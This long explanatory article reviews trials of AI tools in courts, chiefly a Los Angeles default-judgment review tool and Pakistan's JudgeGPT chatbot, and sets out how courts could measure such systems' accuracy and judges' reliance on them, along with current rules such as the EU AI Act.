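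Research on whether citations help people catch errors is mixed. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) finds that explanations of AI advice have rarely led people to rely on it appropriately, and Worledge and colleagues chose citations because evidence that people can check seemed more promising. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this. In its experiment with 308 people, adding links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% when the answers had no explanation. But the Default Assistant also provides explanations, and people in the experiment who saw both links and explanations accepted 77% of wrong answers, almost as many as people who saw neither.

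People rarely check sources, which is part of the problem. In the same experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that citations made people trust a chatbot more even when the links were random, and that participants checked the citations for only about 10% of the answers that had them.

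The Default Assistant makes checking easier than these chatbots did, because it shows the quote directly below the recommendation. But no group in the Los Angeles trial saw recommendations without citations, so the results cannot show how much the citations helped.

### Faster reviews with fewer errors

The trial involved 66 law students in two groups. They received 80 minutes of training, designed with a court lawyer who specialises in these reviews. Each student was then assigned 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Both groups used a website with the same files and checklist, but only one group saw the tool's recommendations.

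The analysis covers 204 reviews in each group. With the tool, average accuracy across the seven requirements was 5.3 percentage points higher, a relative gain of 6.0%, and students spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The published figures imply that accuracy was about 94% with the tool and 88% without it, and that checking all seven requirements took a little over four minutes with the tool and nearly six without it.

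Worledge and colleagues also report precision and recall, because accuracy alone does not distinguish missed defects from rejected valid items. *Precision* is the share of rejected items that were defective, and *recall* is the share of defective items that reviewers rejected. The table shows both for two of the requirements, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| | Charge-off balance, unaided | Charge-off balance, with tool | Debtor's address, unaided | Debtor's address, with tool |
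|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Valid items rejected | 26 | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Precision | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The tool reduced errors on the charge-off balance by 62%, the largest significant reduction in the trial, almost entirely because students rejected fewer valid items. Accuracy also rose on the debtor's address, although students with the tool found slightly fewer defects there.

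In the earlier version of the study, recall for the charge-off balance fell from 0.82 to 0.76 with the tool. After the researchers revised the dataset, which removed 13 reviews from each group, recall rose with the tool, from 0.79 to 0.86. Each change amounts to a difference of one review, so neither is evidence that the tool helps or hurts.

### The errors the tool prevented

Each group made 1,428 decisions (204 reviews of seven requirements), and 89 of the items were defective. The next table totals each group's results and compares them with the results of a hypothetical reviewer who approves everything.

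| | Unaided | With tool | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 67 of 89 | 75 of 89 | 0 of 89 |
| Valid items rejected | 145 | 77 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 88.3% | 93.6% | 93.8% |

The imaginary reviewer scores well on accuracy without being useful, like the program that predicts "dismissed" for every appeal. The students who used the tool were no more accurate, but they found 75 defects that could otherwise have led to wrong judgments.

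The table also shows that 68 of the 76 errors the tool prevented were rejections of valid items. The Los Angeles court seems to have the opposite problem, accepting invalid requests, since it refused none of the 92 requests in the sample. Most of the measured gain therefore came from preventing a mistake the court rarely makes.

The tool made little difference in catching the most serious defects, those that should bar judgment. Students without the tool caught them in 8 of 11 reviews, and students with it in 9. Both groups did much better than the court, which missed all six in its sample. This suggests that a checklist and a few more minutes might help the court more than AI would. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist may have improved accuracy by itself. The students had also just practised on defective cases, so they may have been more suspicious than staff who see thousands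 of routine files.

Using a checklist without the tool would lead reviewers to reject some valid requests, though. Unaided students reported a fatal defect in about 18% of the cases that had none, compared with 9% for students with the tool. Wrongly rejecting a request delays a plaintiff who is entitled to judgment, and the court may have to review the file again. If the court became stricter, the tool's main benefit might be preventing many of these mistakes.

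### Measuring reliance by comparing two groups

The students with the tool saw its recommendation from the start, so nobody knows what they would have decided without it. Worledge and colleagues used the unaided group's decisions on the same cases as a substitute.

The researchers measured over-reliance by counting, among the tool's wrong recommendations, the cases in which a student with the tool accepted the mistake and an unaided student answered correctly. They measured appropriate reliance by counting, among the correct recommendations, the cases in which a student with the tool agreed and an unaided student answered incorrectly.

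This method is limited because it compares different people. Suppose the tool is wrong in 20 reviews. In five, the student with the tool accepts the mistake and the unaided student gets it right. In two, the reverse happens. In some of the five, the unaided student may simply have been more careful. The difference of three is a better estimate of the harm the tool did than five, because differences between students should roughly cancel out over many cases.

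Worledge and colleagues found over-reliance in only a few cases for each requirement. The students caught most of the tool's mistakes, and the gains from appropriate reliance were larger than the losses from over-reliance.

The tool's published accuracy implies that about 104 of its 1,428 recommendations were wrong. Students who used it made 91 errors. Since they caught more than half of the tool's mistakes, at most about 51 of these errors came from accepting a wrong recommendation, so at least about 40 came from rejecting a correct one. Students therefore probably rejected correct recommendations about as often as they accepted wrong ones, and possibly more often.

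Students who accepted every recommendation would have done only slightly worse, with 104 errors instead of 91. The difference between the students with the tool and the tool alone was not statistically significant. Still, the students could evidently tell many of the tool's bad recommendations from the good ones. Their overrides were right a little more than half the time, whereas random overrides would have been right only about 7% of the time.

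### From law students to court staff

Court staff may use the tool differently from students. Many have reviewed hundreds of these cases and had feedback from judges, so they may be quicker to spot a bad recommendation. They may also stop checking after months of mostly correct recommendations, and a four-hour session is too short to show whether that happens. Students are still a defensible choice, since the court is considering giving this work to law clerks, who are often recent graduates.

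The ten-minute limit was longer than the four minutes that staff have. Worledge and colleagues suggest that with less time, unaided reviewers would miss more defects, so the tool might help more. But reviewers with the tool would also have less time to check its quotes, and over-reliance could rise. The tool might also stop saving time if both groups used all the time they had.

When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished items as satisfied. This probably raised the accuracy of slow reviewers, since about 94% of items were valid, but lowered their recall. If more unaided students ran out of time, some of the tool's apparent advantage in finding defects may just be due to its speed. The paper does not report how often reviewers ran out of time or explain why the analysis includes only 408 reviews, when 66 students with 12 cases each could have produced 792.

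GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and newer ones might make fewer mistakes, though they are not better at every part of the task. In Verma's test on court opinions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 60% of the wrong page numbers, compared with 38% for GPT-4.1 and 37% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged the fewest valid citations, at 4%. A court that changed models could therefore see fewer of one kind of error and more of the other.

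The researchers also tested the tool for bias by replacing defendants' names with ones that suggested a different race or gender. Its average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Changing names does not test whether addresses or spending patterns affect the recommendations, or whether reviewers treat defendants differently.

Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court, which could show whether staff keep checking the quotes once they are used to the tool. The court is still revising its review criteria, and some judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay evidence. If they adopt it, the researchers will have to update the tool and the audit, because a file that met the 2025 requirements might not meet the new ones.

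## JudgeGPT in Pakistan and its trial with 1,559 judges

JudgeGPT, a chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges, makes a suggestion only when a judge asks for one, and the judge can ask for anything from a grammar check to a verdict. It therefore has no acceptance rate, unlike the Los Angeles tool, which makes seven recommendations about every file, so researchers can count how many a reviewer accepts. Mehmood and colleagues instead measured how many cases the courts closed, how often litigants appealed, how a language model graded the written judgments, and what the judges typed into the chatbot.

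### The chatbot and the three groups

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. The researchers developed JudgeGPT with the country's Federal Judicial Academy, using OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge enters a question, the program searches 128,292 judgments and 943 statutes for matching words. It adds the ten best passages to the question, and the model writes an answer with footnotes that open the passages. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only cases it has received. The researchers do not report how often it still invents or misreads a case, according to Telkom University's *pakistani judges give their verdict on judgegpt* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article.

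The 1,559 judges, all volunteers, came from 118 district courts and make up about half of Pakistan's trial judges. Each took a six-lecture course, but only the targeted course taught judges how to use JudgeGPT and check its answers. The last two columns show use per judge compared with the control group, which had no access.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Extra logins | Extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
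| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT | 56 | 212 |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | 10 | 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | – | – |

Targeted training clearly increased use, though by less than the difference in the table. Most of the targeted group got access five to eleven months before the general group, and their course included homework that required the chatbot. But after 40 weeks of access, judges with targeted training had still sent more than 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 for judges with general training.

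Use later declined. In March 2025, 692 people logged in at least once, but in May 2026 only 234 of 1,531 registered users did.

In a follow-up survey, 55% of judges in the control group said they used AI systems in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever other tools judges could find, not with judging without AI.

The three groups also did not come from a single random draw. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, 979 judges signed up in February 2024. Of these, 487 were randomly chosen to get access at once, and the other 492 were put on a waiting list until September. All 979 thus ended up in the targeted group, and only the 580 judges who joined later could have been assigned to any of the three.

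### More cases closed, counted by district

Shenzhen's court reported a large rise in output but had no comparison group. The randomised trial in Pakistan has one, but the comparison is less direct than randomisation usually allows, because Pakistan publishes case numbers by district and year, not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues calculated the share of each district's judges who had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024, then checked whether closed cases rose more that year in districts with a higher share.

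A district that went from having no trained judges to having all its judges trained would close an estimated 9,239 more cases a year. At the median share of trained judges, about 20%, the increase would be 1,848 cases, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,201. A few huge districts pull up that average, though. The median district closed about 11,700 cases a year, so 1,848 more would be a 16% rise.

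District totals do not show which judges closed the extra cases. In their cost calculation, Mehmood and colleagues attribute all of them to the trained judges, which gives each one 38.5 more cases a month than the usual 115, a 33% gain. That estimate is hard to reconcile with how little the judges used the tool. From April to August 2024, when almost all users belonged to the first group, the average registered user sent about 21 prompts a month, so each prompt would have had to produce nearly two additional closed cases. A judge can reuse a good template many times, and the course may have taught habits that save time without the chatbot, but the estimate still looks too high. The widely reported saving of $38.50 per dollar spent depends on this estimate. The saving is also hypothetical, since the researchers acknowledge that they observed no reduction in staff or budgets.

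The share of trained judges in a district is only partly random, because judges chose whether to sign up and a lottery then picked from those who did. A district where many judges volunteer for an AI course may also have an energetic chief judge who is clearing the backlog in other ways. Mehmood and colleagues found no significant link between the share and districts' earlier caseloads or court size, which is reassuring but does not rule out a change that began in 2024. A stronger test would compare districts where the same share of judges had signed up, so that differences in the share trained came only from the lottery.

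Courts nationwide closed 4.96 million cases in 2024, up from 3.30 million the year before, and closed criminal cases rose by more than 80%. If each of the 487 judges in the first group closed 462 more cases that year, they account for about a seventh of the national increase. The method removes the part of the increase that all districts shared, but not any extra increase from other causes in districts where more judges had signed up. Mehmood and colleagues also planned in their design document to give the 492 judges on the waiting list the same access in September 2024, four months before the end of the year they were measuring, which would make the two groups harder to compare.

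The published summary statistics for the share of trained judges show an unexplained average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although a share cannot be greater than one. This may be a mistake in one table. If the same values went into the main calculation, a few extreme districts could largely determine the result, and "20% of judges" would not mean a fifth of judges. The estimate stays positive when the researchers leave out any one region, but it is much less certain when they use the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of the share, falling from 15 standard errors above zero to about two.

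Even a fully reliable estimate of the effect on output would measure the combined effect of the chatbot and the targeted course. The general-training and control groups started in February 2025, after the period the court data cover, so the data can't be used to compare output across the trial's three groups.

The registered analysis plan did not include output or appeals among its five primary outcomes. Mehmood and colleagues explain that the court data were not available when they registered the trial. In an earlier registry entry, however, Ash and Mehmood had said they would evaluate case disposal rates, so they had already planned to study output.

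### What an appeal rate measures

If judges closed more cases by deciding them carelessly, more losing parties might appeal, but Mehmood and colleagues found no sign of this. At the median share of trained judges, appeals fell by about 0.17 per 1,000 closed cases, from an average of 19.35, or less than 1%. This drop is too uncertain to count as an improvement, but it is evidence against a large decline in the quality of decisions. If litigants had appealed the extra closed cases at twice the normal rate, the overall rate would have risen by about 6%. The estimate seems precise enough to rule that out, provided the shares of trained judges are right.

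However, the data cover only appeals heard by another judge in the same district court, not those heard by the High Courts. About 98% of the counted appeals are civil, although criminal cases make up more than half of all closed cases. The appeal rate therefore provides almost no information about criminal judgments, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty.

The appeal rate can also fall temporarily when a court speeds up, even if losing parties are just as likely to appeal as before, because the number of closed cases rises before the number of appeals does. A litigant who loses in December, for example, may not appeal until January. One table note describes the count as the "balance" of appeals, a term that court statistics normally use for pending cases. If the researchers counted pending appeals, a court could lower its rate by deciding old appeals faster.

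The more basic difficulty is that people do not appeal simply because a ruling is wrong. A rational litigant appeals if the chance of winning, multiplied by the amount at stake, exceeds the cost. Suppose an appeal costs $400. A tenant who wrongly loses $300 will not appeal, even with an 80% chance of winning, because the expected gain is only $240. A company that rightly loses $50,000 will appeal with a 5% chance, because the expected gain is $2,500. Using the appeal rate to measure errors would therefore include the correct ruling and leave out the wrong one. Some parties also appeal just to postpone payment.

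AI can change the appeal rate without changing how many rulings are correct. If a chatbot makes a judgment clearer and more confidently worded, the losing party may decide that an appeal is hopeless. That is a benefit when the ruling is correct, but when it is wrong, the better writing helps to hide the error, and the lower appeal rate still improves the court's statistics.

Reversals are better evidence, but Mehmood and colleagues expect it will take several years before they can measure them. The share of appeals that succeed can change even when the court's accuracy does not. If litigants appeal 20 of every 1,000 rulings and win five, the reversal rate is 25%. If clearer judgments then discourage ten hopeless appeals, the rate doubles to 50%, although the court has made the same mistakes. The number of reversals per 1,000 rulings stays at five. That measure still misses wrong rulings that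 nobody appeals, which only something like the expert audit in Los Angeles can find.

### A language model as the grader

To assess the judgments directly, the researchers collected about 4,000 opinions that participating judges had written before and after their courses. They used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to compare pairs of opinions by the same judge on clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group.

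About half of this 17-point gap comes from the control group scoring below 50%. Its judges may have written worse opinions after their course, but it seems more likely that they picked a strong opinion to submit first, that their later cases were harder, or that ties lowered the score. Judges could choose which opinions to submit as coursework, and the two opinions in a pair concern different cases.

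The gap is also uncertain. The estimate comes from 259 judges, a sixth of those in the trial, and its 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 34 points. That interval may be too narrow, because group assignment only weakly predicted who used JudgeGPT in this small sample. A test that allows for this problem does not rule out zero effect (p = 0.19).

Two Pakistani lawyers checked the model's grading on 90 pairs, without knowing which opinion came first. Leaving out ties, they agreed with each other 73.0% of the time and with the model 70.6% of the time. When both lawyers preferred the same opinion, the model agreed in 75.9% of cases. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. If one opinion in each pair was better and the graders' mistakes were unrelated, these figures would imply that each lawyer was right about 84% of the time and the model about 80%.

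The model is therefore nearly as good a grader as one of the lawyers, in the sense that it picks the same winners. Random mistakes at this rate would also shrink the measured gap between the groups, so the true improvement could be larger than 17 points. Mistakes that all lean one way are more worrying, and a language model may rate text more highly when language models helped write it, because of its smooth, orderly style. The chatbot and the grader also come from the same company. A detection program classified 15% of the text in the control group's later opinions as AI-generated, and the share was about 8.5 percentage points higher in the group given JudgeGPT and targeted training.

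The grader's agreement with the lawyers cannot show whether it has this bias. It could agree with them in 70% of pairs and still favour the more polished opinion in most of the other 30%. Google's Gemini agreed with GPT-5-mini 70.0% of the time, but that does not settle the question either, since both models may share the bias. How often the lawyers preferred the later opinion in each group would be more informative. Mehmood and colleagues have the grades to calculate this, though 90 pairs would give only a rough answer.

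Lawyers can be swayed by good prose too, and neither they nor the model had the case file. An opinion that summarises the evidence clearly but inaccurately could win every comparison. These grades measure how well a judgment reads as legal writing, which has some value to the parties, not whether the right side won.

The other text measures are weaker. Length and readability did not change significantly, and neither shows whether a judgment is correct. The number of statutes and precedents cited fell by an estimated 2.9, from an average of 7.4 in the control group, with a margin of error of about six either way. GPT-5-mini also scored the opinions for bias against women and in favour of Islam, and neither score changed significantly. However, the data are still compatible with a rise in the gender bias score of more than half the control group's average.

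### The researchers' defence and their critics

In the article reposted by Telkom University, Mehmood defends the grading mainly by arguing that it was not feasible to have legal experts evaluate large numbers of judgments. The paper calls the model's grades an "informative, but necessarily noisy, proxy" and offers them as an early signal while appeals are still being decided. The researchers also point out that several different measures could have revealed a decline and none clearly did. This is a fair argument against a large decline, because if overworked judges had started signing nonsensical judgments, litigants or the two lawyers would probably have noticed some of them. It is much weaker against a small rise in wrong outcomes, which well-written opinions could conceal from all of these measures.

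John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology at La Trobe University, accepts that the judges handled more cases more quickly, but told IEEE Spectrum it was "not that clear" whether the quality of justice is better. The economist David Autor called the 6.3% gain credible and expected it to grow as more judges used the tool. In Pakistan, the barrister Salahuddin Ahmed warned more generally that using AI in rulings could lead to wrong judgments (Geo News, *AI use in judicial rulings can lead to erroneous judgments*, 2026).

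The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* suggests that the gains from JudgeGPT are probably a minimum, because newer models write better and fabricate less. That may be true of the technology, but judges' use of JudgeGPT fell through early 2026 even though the researchers had already updated its model once.

### What the judges asked for

Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to assign one main intention to each chatbot conversation, based only on the judge's messages. The table gives the average across 805 judges.

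| What the judge wanted | Share of conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the law | 55% | Precedents for dismissing an injunction application |
| Help with something already decided | 17% | Simplify a judgment for the litigants |
| A decision, reasons or a ruling from the AI | 18% | Whether a man accused of smuggling should get bail |
| Feedback on the judge's own work | 4% | Whether the reasons for granting bail are sound |

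The third row, which the researchers call "substantive AI delegation", covers requests where the judge supplies little beyond the facts and leaves the outcome, the reasoning or the text of the ruling to the chatbot. Half of the judges delegated in no more than 12.5% of their conversations, while at least one did so in all of them. The researchers also labelled conversations by task, and in about 8% the judge asked outright how to rule in a particular case. One judge described two brothers' dispute over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

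Delegation was rare relative to the judges' workload. An active user had about 11 conversations a month, roughly two of which involved delegation, while the average judge decides more than a hundred cases a month. If each of those two conversations concerned a different case, judges delegated in less than 2% of their cases.

Targeted training led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising text and less for open legal questions, where invented answers are a greater risk. Mehmood and colleagues also report that training made judges more likely to decide for themselves and have the AI carry out the decision. According to the article reposted by Telkom University, training also lowered the proportion of inappropriate delegation, but the paper's text gives no figure for this.

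Trained judges used the chatbot so much more that a lower proportion would not mean less delegation. If 18% of their 212 prompts delegated a decision or a ruling, that is about 38 prompts per judge, more than the 25 that judges with general training sent for any purpose. The calculation is rough because the 18% describes conversations, not prompts. Still, the course probably increased the number of questions judges handed over, even if it led them to use the chatbot more responsibly in the average conversation.

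Researchers could not have learned any of this from an acceptance rate. Suppose one judge types that the defendant is acquitted and asks for an order, while another pastes in the facts and asks who should win. Both get a draft acquittal and sign it. An acceptance rate would count the two cases the same way, even though the first judge made the decision and the second may not have. The logs record what each judge asked before seeing any suggestion, so researchers can tell the cases apart without asking judges in a survey whether they deferred.

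The researchers did not match the chats to the final rulings, so the chats do not show whether judges deferred to the answers. *Delegation* describes what a judge asked for, while deference means that the answer changed her decision. The judge who asked who should win may have been testing a view she already held, or may have read the answer and ruled the other way. A request for information can also be misread. A judge who asks for precedents for dismissing an application counts as seeking information, although she may have already decided to dismiss it and want only support. In that case the chatbot helps her justify the decision, much as the drafting model does in Shenzhen.

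The chat labels need checking, because the researchers validated the grades for opinions against two lawyers but describe no similar check for the chats. Having Pakistani judges or lawyers label a few hundred conversations would show how often the model confuses a request for a decision with a request for help writing one up.

The logs cover only JudgeGPT. More than half of the control judges regularly used some AI system in their work, and nobody has published a record of what they asked it. Mehmood and colleagues warn against using such data to discipline judges for delegating to AI. If a court did so, other judges could take their most questionable requests to a commercial chatbot instead.

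## What a study would have to show to validate a judicial AI system

The Pakistani trial did not measure how often the right side won. A court that wants to know this about its own AI system will need several studies, because each can provide only part of the answer. It makes sense to begin with studies that cannot affect a litigant.

### Tests that cannot affect a litigant

In a *silent run*, the system processes the court's new cases and stores its suggestions where neither judges nor their staff can see them. The judges decide as usual, and the court then compares their decisions with the suggestions. This measures how often judges agree with the system without seeing its suggestions, a figure that is missing for Prometea's 33 approvals. If the court also has a reference standard, the run measures the system's accuracy on the cases the court receives. Because the system makes its suggestion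 before the judge has written anything, it cannot infer the outcome from the judge's statement of the facts, as many prediction programs did.

A silent run cannot show what judges would do with the suggestions, and high agreement may only mean that the tool makes the same mistakes as the judges. A court would also have to repeat the run after each update because, as Williams points out, AI models change continuously, sometimes under the same version name.

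The next test uses *planted errors*. Judges decide simulated cases in which researchers have made some of the AI's suggestions wrong. Because the researchers know which suggestions a careful judge should reject, they can count how many of those each judge accepts. The errors should include omissions, such as a missing precedent, which are harder to notice than false statements.

Researchers should never plant errors in live cases, because a judge who missed one might wrongly evict a tenant. Simulated cases avoid this risk, but judges know they are being tested, which may make them more careful than usual, or less careful because nobody's home is at stake. Judges will soon become suspicious if a quarter of the suggestions are wrong, but if only one in twenty is wrong, a judge who works through 40 files will see just two errors, too few to measure how often that judge catches them.

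Courts would need somewhere to run such tests. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin 2026) proposes a secure system, run by the judiciary, in which judges and staff could compare leading models and study their failures. Stanford's version serves nearly 40,000 people, needs one or two full-time engineers, and costs tens of thousands of dollars a month in model fees. Judges would learn a lot about the tools from unstructured experimentation, but it would produce an error rate only if someone chose the cases and established the correct answers beforehand.

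### Tests with live cases

Once judges start to see suggestions, the court can ask them to record a *provisional decision* before reading each one. The record then shows when a judge changed her decision after reading the suggestion, and in which direction.

However, recording a provisional decision may anchor judges to it, so the study could understate how much suggestions influence judges who don't record one. The study could also overstate that influence if judges rush their provisional decisions because they know a suggestion is coming. A court can check for both effects by requiring provisional decisions in a random half of cases. If judges accept 89% of suggestions in those cases and 95% in the rest, the requirement lowers acceptance by six percentage points.

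*Random assignment* of cases, as in Dane County, avoids the problem because nobody has to record a first answer. It gives the best evidence on whether the tool changed decisions, saved time or, given a reference standard, improved accuracy. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that the design can have more than two groups. In a third group, for example, judges could see the tool's quotes from the file but no recommendation.

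The result is only an average across judges. As in Dane County, what judges learn from the suggestions may also affect their decisions in cases without them. Assigning each judge to work either always with the suggestions or always without them prevents this, but the study then needs many more cases, because decisions by the same judge tend to be similar.

### Checking the final decisions

To measure accuracy in live cases, the court can ask a *blind panel* to decide a sample of them again. Each panel member works alone from the file, without seeing the AI's suggestion or the first judge's ruling. This method covers cases that nobody appeals, and it can reveal omissions because the panel redoes the work instead of reviewing a draft.

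The panel should decide the outcome before reading any judgment, since good prose can sway experts. Ho and Martin describe a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of other professors in about 75% of comparisons. Williams objects that the study measured preference, not correctness. Panels also usually see only the paper record, so they are a poor check on a judge who disbelieved a witness in person, and they may share the first judge's misunderstanding of the law.

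A panel can test whether judges improve on the tool without reading every file. In cases with two possible outcomes, judges do better than the tool alone only if more than half of their overrides are right. If judges override 5% of 1,350 suggestions, the panel can check this by deciding only the overridden cases, about 68 in all. It would also need to decide a sample of the cases where judges accepted the suggestion to estimate how many errors they missed.

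*Appeals and reversals* come last because they take years. They can support a claim that higher courts are not finding more errors than before, but not a claim about rulings that nobody appeals. Reversals are also rare. If courts normally reverse five of every 1,000 decisions, a study needs about 4,700 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of that rate.

### How many cases a study needs

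Suppose judges decide 90% of cases correctly without the tool, and the court wants to know whether the tool raises this to 93%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that does not exist (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). The number of cases needed in each group is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 0.03² ≈ 1,350

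The first bracket reflects the two accepted risks, the second measures how much results vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the improvement. Detecting an improvement half as large would therefore require roughly four times as many cases.

The Los Angeles court receives up to 30,000 default requests a year, so it can receive 2,700 in about five weeks. Checking them would take about 1,900 hours, or almost a year's work for one person, if three people each spent 14 minutes on every file, as in the Los Angeles audit.

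Mistakes in the reference standard further increase the number of cases needed. If the panel is wrong in a random 5% of cases, true accuracies of 90% and 93% will appear as 86% and 88.7%. Because the gap is smaller and the results vary more, the study needs about 2,400 cases per group. Assigning judges to groups, rather than individual cases, also increases the number. With 50 cases per judge and a modest correlation of 0.05 between one judge's results, the original 1,350 cases per group becomes about 4,700.

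A study that records each judge's provisional decision before showing the AI's suggestion needs far fewer cases, because it compares the same judge's decisions on the same file. If suggestions change 5.6% of decisions and the net gain in accuracy is three percentage points, about 490 cases in total are enough. The smaller sample is adequate only if recording the first decision does not itself change the result much.

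It is harder to measure how well judges catch errors. If the tool is right 95% of the time, 1,000 cases contain only 50 wrong suggestions. If judges reject 25 of them, the estimated catch rate is 50%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 384 wrong suggestions, or about 7,700 cases. The problem gets worse as tools improve. A tool that is right 99% of the time makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, and the margin grows to about 31 points. Courts therefore need planted errors most when they test the most accurate tools, because live cases contain too few real ones.

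### What to publish beside an acceptance rate

Most courts will not run all of these studies, but any court that publishes an acceptance rate could also publish the figures readers need to interpret it. The table shows an example for an invented housing court.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 950 of 1,000 suggestions (95%) |
| Unaided agreement | 88%, from a silent run |
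| Right suggestions accepted | 930 of 950 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 20 of 50 |
| Reference standard | Majority of three judges who decided from the file alone; unanimous in 87% of cases |
| Selection of cases | All rent claims from January to June, except 140 that the tool could not read |
| Median time per case | 11 minutes, compared with 14 without the tool |
| Range across judges | Acceptance from 88% to 99.6% |
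| Wrong suggestions accepted, by litigant | 14 of 30 where the tenant had no lawyer, 6 of 20 where the tenant had one |

The figures beside the acceptance rate show that judges rejected 30 of the 50 wrong suggestions and 20 of the 950 right ones, so final accuracy was 96% if each case had two possible outcomes. A judge who accepts 99.6% of suggestions can't have caught many of the tool's errors unless it made very few in her cases. The difference between tenants with and without lawyers could easily be due to chance in such a small sample, but it would justify a larger check. The 140 unreadable files also matter, because excluding difficult cases tends to make a tool look better.

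Results for individual judges are the most sensitive. Judges who expect to be publicly ranked may start overriding the AI's suggestions just to look independent, so it is probably better to publish the range of results without names.

### What current rules require

Among five recent laws, policies and proposals, only the EU's AI Act requires anyone to measure accuracy.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Measurement required | Main duties |
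|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk rules apply to judicial systems from 2 December 2027 | The tool's accuracy | Human oversight, awareness of automation bias |
| New York courts' interim policy | In force | None | Training and approved tools |
| New York Part 161 | In force since June 2026 | None | Lawyers and litigants verify their filings, if the judge adopts the model rule |
| California SB 574 | Signed 30 September 2026 | None | Arbitrators may not delegate decisions; lawyers verify AI output |
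| New York S.10741 | Bill | None | Judges may not knowingly or recklessly use invented authority |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the EU's rules for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated briefing, *AI Act* (2025).

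The European Commission has published examples of court tools that count as high-risk. They include systems that draft judgments or only the reasoning, as in Shenzhen, and systems that suggest a result based on similar past cases, as Prometea does. Transcription and ordinary database searches do not count. A tool that checks a judge's finished draft for factual questions she has not addressed can be exempt if it does not suggest the answers. The exemption gives courts a reason to let the judge decide first, but a judge who gets used to reports that find no gaps may stop looking for them herself.

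The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions for use of a high-risk system to state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it. It does not set a minimum accuracy or prescribe a reference standard. A developer could therefore report agreement with past rulings, which would reproduce the problems of the prediction studies. The figure would also describe the tool alone, but a court needs to know how accurate its judges are when they use the tool.

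artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the text on human oversight. Developers must enable the people who oversee a system to override it and to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that this duty falls on developers, although the bias also depends on conditions in the workplace that only the court controls. They add that it would be hard to prove in a given system that automation bias had occurred, because the correct decision is often unknown. Planted errors largely solve this second problem, since the researchers choose cases with a known answer. The Act doesn't explicitly require such a test, and a warning on the screen might be enough to satisfy the duty of awareness.

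New York relies on procedure to govern AI use in its courts. The Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) reports that court staff must complete a training course before they use AI and may use only approved tools. Williams explains that approval means a tool is technologically safe, not that it is suitable for a particular task. The courts' advisory committee adds that judges may delegate drafting but not judgment, and should independently verify AI output. Williams argues that such rules substitute process for evidence, because nobody can know how much checking is enough without knowing how often the tool fails. A state bar report recommends that legal aid organisations track error rates and the share of outputs that reviewers accept on first review, but Williams warns that a high share may reflect "a reliable tool or a lenient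 reviewer".

New York already has some of the data a validation study would need. Its courts keep judges' and staff members' prompts as records subject to audit, so researchers could study what judges ask for, as they did in Pakistan.

California's SB 574 mainly concerns lawyers and arbitrators. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), prohibits arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. It is unclear whether an arbitrator who approves an AI-drafted award, as in the American Arbitration Association's system, has delegated part of that process. The signed law does not bar judges from delegating decisions, although the R Street Institute, a think tank, described the bill that the state senate passed in January as doing so. For judges, the law only orders the state's Judicial Council to revisit its existing standard on generative AI.

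The New York bill goes further for judges but covers a narrower mistake. It would treat knowingly or recklessly relying on invented legal authority as misconduct. Using AI would not in itself be misconduct, according to the Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026), despite its headline. The disciplinary commission would have to consider whether the error affected the outcome and what verification procedures or training the judge had. A judge who accepted a wrong suggestion supported by real cases would not break this rule.

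A ban on delegation is still useful because it makes clear who is responsible. But it is hard to enforce without measurement, because the case file does not show whether the judge checked a draft before signing it.

Courts can demand measured error rates. For over a decade they have accepted software that finds relevant documents in large collections of evidence, based on statistics from samples that people have checked. Williams explains that this works because the collection is fixed, people can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. Checking default judgments is fairly similar, but drafting a full judgment is not, because two good drafts may differ and a single invented case is unacceptable however low the average error rate.

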